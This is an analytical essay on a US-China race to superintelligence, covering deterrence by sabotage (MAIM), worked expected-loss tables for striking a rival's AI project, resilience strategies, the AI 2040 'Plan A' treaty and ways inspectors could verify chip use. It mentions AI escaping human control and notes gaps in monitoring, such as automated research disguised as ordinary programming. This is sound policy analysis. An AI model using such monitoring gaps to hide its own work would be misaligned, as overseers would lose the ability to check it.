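Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They point out that neither China nor the United States has the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China does not talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that American-linked actors almost entirely created the story of such a race. They also think the sale of H200 chips suggests that Washington hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing.

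Some people fear that American talk of racing for superintelligence could push Chinese leaders into a race they hadn't wanted. The United States might then lose the race or provoke a war, or AI might escape everyone's control.

Rendall and colleagues would rather have Washington share its safety research. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accident on either side would have harmed both. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence, since no state gains if its rival loses control of one. They also want Chinese experts included in the international forums on AI safety. Both steps would require little of the United States and would signal that it doesn't want a race. But some safety methods might also make AI more useful, and a government that thinks it is racing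 would hesitate to share them.

Their reading of China fits the plans for "AI+", the open models and the scattered chips, but it has two weaknesses. First, the sources they cite for China's public behaviour date from spring 2025 to spring 2026, before Alibaba announced its 20 gigawatts and Zhipu and Xiaomi showed systems that improve themselves. Second, the origin of a story doesn't settle whether it is true.

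### The case that it is, or soon could be

One reason to distrust this picture is that official plans contain what a government wants others to read. A state that meant to overtake the United States by surprise would talk about factories and cooperation, as China does, and would have reason to encourage an American slowdown while it caught up.

Xi could also change China's plans in a month. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner expected China to compete in earnest once the Party "wakes up to AGI", and the *Qiushi* article could be a sign that this is happening. China has the electricity to compete, a government used to directing industry and several companies that already know how to train strong models. If the United States gave up its lead because of China's current plans, it would need years to regain it.

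Beijing could also drift into an intelligence explosion without secretly planning one, as Washington might, by not intervening while companies strengthen the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Alibaba can pursue Wu's third stage without an order from Xi, and a government that tells its companies to move fast may not notice which of them no longer direct their AI development.

I would put more weight on the chips than on the speeches here.

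China is unlikely to be making a secret bid now, because it would need a large share of the country's best chips, which are scarce and already in use serving paying customers. This is much weaker evidence that China won't make a bid in 2028, when it may have more chips and its companies may have better automated researchers. The United States can't justify a crash programme today as a response to a Chinese one, but a government concerned about a Chinese bid should want to know quickly if the situation changes.

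### Signs that would settle it

The most useful signs that China is racing are actions that would be hard to fake. Rendall and colleagues' comparison with the nuclear race suggests two signs, secrecy and technology controls. The others follow from what an intelligence explosion would require.

| What to watch | What would suggest a bid | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The state pools the best chips in one project | *Study Times* wants the market to allocate resources; no sign by August 2026 of merged projects |
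| Open models | Companies stop releasing their best models and research | Open release is still a central strategy |
| Use of compute | Large amounts move from customers to automated research | Alibaba's plans point to cloud sales |
| State goals | A budget and deadline for superintelligence or automated research | The published goals are about adoption |
| Safety rules | Regulators exempt a national project, or drop their warnings about loss of control | The 2026 framework strengthened the warnings |

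No single sign would be enough to show that China is racing. A company might stop releasing its models because it wants to charge for them, and a government might pool chips because local data centres are losing money. But if, within the same few months, the chips moved to one guarded site, the leading researchers stopped publishing and open releases ended, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation.

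Restraint would also leave evidence. Beijing could require companies to report how much of their research AI does, or make them wait before using a new model to develop its successor, as Anthropic is trying to do. Such a rule would burden Chinese companies, so it would be better evidence of the government's intentions than another speech about human control. The 2026 framework calls only for attention and vigilance.

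Outsiders would find it easier to see a race begin than to confirm that one had stopped. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States doesn't yet have the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence. Chinese officials would have the same problem verifying that OpenAI or Anthropic had stopped.

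## Deterring a rival's attempt

If an intelligence explosion could make one state dominant, other states have reason to stop it, by force if necessary. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence based on that motive, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Each power would expect its rivals to sabotage any bid for sole dominance in AI, and would therefore not make one. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which a superpower that started a nuclear war could expect to be destroyed in it.

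A state could deliberately hand its AI research over to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this an "intelligence recursion", meaning "fully autonomous AI research and development" as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. They consider it the most plausible route to dominance because it could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

A rival would feel threatened whether the bid succeeded or failed. If it succeeded, the winner could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and perhaps escape nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia, for example, would be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. If the developer lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, including the developer's allies.

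The response would escalate in steps. A state would start with espionage, which intelligence agencies need little justification to conduct. It could then use covert cyberattacks to degrade the training of new models and, if those failed, physically damage the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought in 2025 that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already roughly described the situation, since states had both the motive and the means to sabotage rivals' AI projects. To make it more stable, they wanted states to explain in advance which actions would bring which response, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

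There is little public sign that the threat of sabotage deters anyone yet. OpenAI has announced a date for an automated researcher that would set its own questions, which is close to what MAIM is supposed to prevent. Mazarr observes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat. States may well be able to sabotage each other's projects, but developers have no reason to change their plans if nobody has threatened them.

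### When striking looks better than waiting

A simple calculation shows how such a threat could become real. Suppose a state learns that its rival has begun a bid. It thinks the bid has a 50% chance of producing superintelligence, and that the developer would then have a 20% chance of losing control. Let d be the probability that a superintelligence under control would give its owner a decisive advantage. If defeat and loss of control each count as a loss of 100, the expected loss from waiting is

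50 × (0.2 + 0.8d)

The state could instead launch a physical attack, which has a 60% chance of stopping the project and a 30% chance of starting a major war. Or it could try covert cyber sabotage, which has a 25% chance of stopping the project and a 5% chance of starting a war. A war counts as a loss of 60, and if the project survives, the original danger remains.

| Belief in a decisive advantage (d) | Expected loss from waiting | From cyber sabotage | From physical attack | Best choice |
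|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10.5 | 22 | Wait |
| 10% | 14 | 13.5 | 23.6 | Sabotage |
| 50% | 30 | 25.5 | 30 | Sabotage |
| 90% | 46 | 37.5 | 36.4 | Attack |

Only the state's belief about the project changes from row to row. The political scientist Karl Mueller makes this point in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, where he argues that fear of a disarming strike made possible by AI could lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike is a fantasy.

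The probabilities are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how bad a war would be. If a war were as bad as defeat, physical attack would never be better than waiting, however strongly the state believed in a decisive advantage. Nuclear powers are usually in this position, unless their leaders convince themselves that they can keep the war limited.

Waiting can also make an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose the developer is spreading its chips across more sites, so that an attack with a 60% chance of success today would have only a 20% chance in six months. At 90% belief, the later attack has an expected loss of about 55, which is worse than doing nothing. If a state waits to check its intelligence, an attack may no longer be worthwhile, so it is tempted to strike on weak evidence.

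The threat of sabotage also has to persuade the developer not to try. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary published the same month as the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that it might not. A state would lose about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival sabotage it, so it might as well try.

Suppose the developer has a 25% chance of getting past the saboteurs and values success at 100. To make the attempt not worthwhile, sabotage in the other 75% of cases must inflict a loss of more than 33, in addition to the loss of the project itself. Destroying data centres that also serve paying customers might do that much damage, but it is far more likely to start a war than quietly spoiling a training run, which does too little damage to deter the developer.

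Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. If rivals reserve their harshest response for fully automated research, the developer has reason to choose slower methods. It must also spend money on protection instead of research. If it ignores every warning, others learn what it intends. These are real benefits, but they slow a bid rather than deter it.

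### Seeing an attempt in time

Satellite images would show little of a software-driven explosion, because it could start inside existing data centres. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would have more trouble observing one another's progress than MAIM assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is true, but poor visibility weakens a strategy of timely sabotage more than one that doesn't depend on timing.

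Estimates also differ on how much time a rival has. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that fully automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. The worked example with r = 1.5 supports their view, since most of the leader's advantage appears only after the first year. A rival could still act in time if it took a year to notice the bid and decide what to do, but probably not if it took eighteen months.

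Experience at Anthropic suggests that a year is not a lot of time. METR took eleven weeks to measure the company's acceleration from the inside. A foreign intelligence agency would have to reach a similar judgement from stolen files and intercepted messages, then persuade a head of government to act on it.

Better security would make this harder still. Hendrycks and Khoja cite weak security at AI companies as one reason sabotage is feasible. The United States wants to tighten that security to stop theft, but doing so would also keep out a Chinese spy who might have reported that nothing alarming was happening.

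### Stopping it without a war

A frontier data centre is a conspicuous target. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest sites give off too much heat to be easily built underground, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. But Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, as Mazarr recalls in his later essay.

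An intelligence explosion that depends on software is harder to sabotage. If an attack destroys one site, the automated researchers can continue on the remaining chips, and better algorithms survive in any copy of the files. Destroying a large training run also does less damage when progress depends on thousands of small experiments rather than on that run.

Sabotage can still be useful if it only delays the project. In the worked example, a two-month interruption at the tenfold pace would erase most of a four-month leader's advantage, just as a voluntary pause would. A rival that could cause such interruptions quietly and repeatedly might stay in the race without a missile strike. It would also need to be confident that the other side would not treat the third or fourth interruption as an act of war.

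China also has so much less AI compute than the United States that it would have to destroy most of America's to bring the two level. American officials might conclude that they could stop a Chinese project but that China couldn't stop theirs. Malfunction would then be assured only for China's project, and the United States would have no reason to hold back.

### The threshold and the threat

MAIM requires rivals to share some idea of what would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the trigger, such as a huge fleet of AIs building the next generation without humans. They agree that a label as vague as "AGI" would be useless.

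Their threshold is flawed because a company can get most of the way to it without crossing it. Anthropic's research has already sped up without reaching full autonomy. A company could keep a few employees approving decisions they barely understand and deny that its research was fully automated. It might even believe this if it had reached that point gradually, without planning to.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have said that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Governments could start with a vague warning and make it clearer in regular talks. The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing might help them clarify it.

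But both governments can see a blackout, whereas two honest observers could disagree about when a rise in the share of research done by AI became intolerable. Vague threats probably work better against sudden acts than gradual ones, because there is no obvious moment to carry them out when a rival advances gradually.

Making the threat credible is also difficult. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear development. This is a useful precedent for preventive sabotage, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while both of the main AI powers do. They add that MAIM doesn't depend on the developer knowing who attacked it, so covert action would be enough. Covert action lowers the risk to the attacker but makes the threat harder to communicate, because a state that wants its warnings taken seriously has to admit that it is prepared to carry them out.

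Wildeford and Delaney criticise the analogy between MAIM and nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War each superpower could retaliate after a first strike, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM requires both sides to stay permanently ready to strike first. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studied the other's research with growing paranoia. They also noted that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent it.

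Hendrycks and Khoja don't claim that MAIM works like nuclear deterrence. They argue that states will consider sabotage anyway, and that agreed steps and better transparency would make it less chaotic. They are probably right that states will consider it, since states can spy and prepare cyberattacks without a new doctrine. But they also want governments to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that look like an escalation, which would leave valuable data centres exposed to a rival that may misread what they are for.

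### Making a lost race survivable

Frelinger and Mueller, researchers at RAND, propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it.

Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither fell decisively behind, and prepare their societies for attacks and accidents involving AI, including through stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and practice at running essential services while systems are down. Mazarr would also disperse, hide and defend data centres.

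The calculation above shows why preparation could help. Suppose it halves the loss from a rival's decisive advantage from 100 to 50, because the country can hold out until it catches up. At 90% belief, the expected loss from waiting falls from 46 to 28, which is below the 29.2 from physical attack. Sabotage still has the lowest expected loss, at 24, so the country would still choose it. This example leaves the loss from a runaway AI unchanged, although some of the same preparations might reduce that too.

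A RAND paper from July 2026 goes further and suggests that a country or company that lost the race to advanced AI might pull ahead afterwards if it were better at withstanding AI-caused disruption. This is plausible if the winner's own systems cause much of the disruption, but resilience wouldn't help a country that the winner had already disarmed.

Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one side could impose its will. That assumption fits the slow start of the worked example, but not its last few months. Protecting a power grid also takes years, so a country would have to start well before it knew whether the transition would be gradual or sudden.

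A promise not to attack also gives little assurance, as Mazarr partly admits when he says that promises alone would not overcome the lack of trust. A state that believed its survival was at stake would probably break the promise. Dispersed and hidden data centres would make an attack less tempting, but they would also suit a state preparing its own bid. Rivals would then find it harder to tell whether a state was guarding against attack or preparing a bid, which is the problem Hendrycks and Khoja want transparency to solve.

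### Agreeing to wait until 2040

Resilience leaves both sides free to trigger an intelligence explosion. *AI 2040* describes an agreement that would stop both sides from doing so. The AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026. Its main scenario, Plan A, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the agreement would work between governments that expect each other to cheat:

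1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and look for large data centres, and expect to find about 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side's inspectors can enter.
4. They set a ceiling on what AI may be able to do, and raise it together as safety research allows.

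AI companies could keep training and selling models below the ceiling. In the mid-2030s, the two governments would hold the ceiling at about the level of the most brilliant people and use systems at that level for years of safety research before raising it. China might accept because it is behind and would prefer an enforced tie to losing.

The hidden 1.5% of chips limits how long this could last. If research speed were proportional to compute, a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips would take about a century to make the progress that takes eighteen months in the worked example. The AI Futures Project estimates a little over a decade. The lower figure is more prudent, since research slows less than proportionally as compute shrinks, and small projects can borrow ideas from large ones.

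*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a proposal of the same kind as *AI 2040*. It would limit the computation in a training run, track chips and prohibit dangerous research until people could build superintelligence safely. The ban on research addresses the self-improvement loop most directly, but it would be the hardest part for inspectors to check.

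### What inspectors could measure

Verification starts with chips because they are easier to count than ideas. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cites frontier AI's need for large amounts of compute as one reason to start there. Inspectors could use security features built into the chips, attach separate monitoring devices, or rely on interviews and protected whistleblowers. Combining several independent methods would help because anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them.

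| What inspectors want to know | How they could find out | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Sales records, factory inspections, searches for large data centres | Chips hidden before the agreement |
| Whether a site is training a new model | Limits on data traffic; repeating a sample of the recorded work | Training methods that need little traffic |
| Whether AI is doing AI research | Reading the work; interviews and whistleblowers | Research disguised as ordinary programming |

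The traffic limit hinders training a model more than using it. During training, racks of chips must constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas a rack that serves customers sends mostly text. If inspectors limited each rack to ten megabytes a second, a full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send. Ordinary training needs an exchange every few seconds. Engineers are developing methods that exchange far less data, but nobody knows how well these will work for the largest models.

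Inspectors could also record what goes into and out of each rack, and repeat a random sample of the work on a separate computer to see whether the results match. If they repeated one job in a thousand, a cheat who needed to run 5,000 forbidden jobs would have less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. But the separate computer might leak trade secrets or customers' data if inspectors control it, or hide what the program really does if the host controls it.

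A third safeguard is to wipe each rack's memory periodically, so that nobody can build a new model on it piece by piece. When the engineering firm Amodo Design tried to do this in a way an inspector could trust, wiping one rack took about 24 hours. Other designs might take less than an hour.

None of these methods identifies the start of an intelligence explosion well. An automated researcher that writes code or plans an experiment is a finished model in use, and its traffic looks like a customer's. Inspectors who only stopped the training of new models would leave millions of automated researchers free to look for better algorithms. Somebody would have to read what the AIs are working on to catch them. Plan A accepts this and would make new algorithms public, which few companies or armies would welcome.

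Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses overlap so closely that effective inspection would expose a country's economic and military secrets. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful about some kinds of agreement, but see severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI on weapons. According to Astral Codex Ten, the tools for monitoring data centres could be ready within one or two years. Many of these tools have not yet been built, let alone tested against a state that is trying to cheat.

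### Enforcing the limit

Plan A also ultimately relies on sabotage. Each side would put nearly all its data centres within the other's reach, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the other government. If one side cheated, the other would withhold permission and destroy the data centres. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It solves a problem that MAIM leaves open, because neither side would have to attack the other's homeland to destroy its data centres.

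Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan would also make a breach far more dangerous. The plan stops most software progress around 2030 but lets the stock of chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheat could also use all the algorithms that the agreement banned.

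The victim might also decide not to retaliate. Destroying the other side's data centres would wreck much of the victim's own economy, because the other side would destroy its data centres in return. It would also make catching up harder for China. In the scenario's 2040, China has more than half as much compute as the United States, but each country also keeps chips in storage that the other can't reach, and China's stored compute is only a tenth of the United States'. A Chinese leader who had just learned of an American breach would have to give up most of China's chips and fall further behind, because they believed a fast explosion was too dangerous for anyone to win. China's leaders would have to keep believing this through every change of leadership until 2040.

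Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. The proposal would also conflict with the understanding between Trump and Xi that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously.

Another option is to stop building chips and let software advance slowly under supervision. An explosion would then have less compute to run on, and adding chips later, if governments found they could enforce the limit, would be much easier than destroying surplus ones. But better algorithms can leak, which makes them harder to contain than data centres, and Forethought thinks capability gained from more hardware is probably safer than that gained from new software. It leans towards starting with software but isn't sure.

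The agreement also needs a way to make decisions. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A details how governments would see each other's compute, but not how they would decide what to allow. Each time they raised the ceiling, the two rivals would have to agree that AI had become safe enough. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the AI Futures Project gives Plan A or something similar a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and sees about a 15% risk of catastrophe even if it does.

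Governments could start developing inspections without an agreement. The American think tank IFP recommends that the government and industry build one fully verifiable data centre, and that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor foreign compute. Engineers could use the data centre to test whether inspectors can tell automated research from ordinary use. But IFP also wants to extend the American lead, which would give Beijing reason to suspect that the monitoring was meant to help the United States win.
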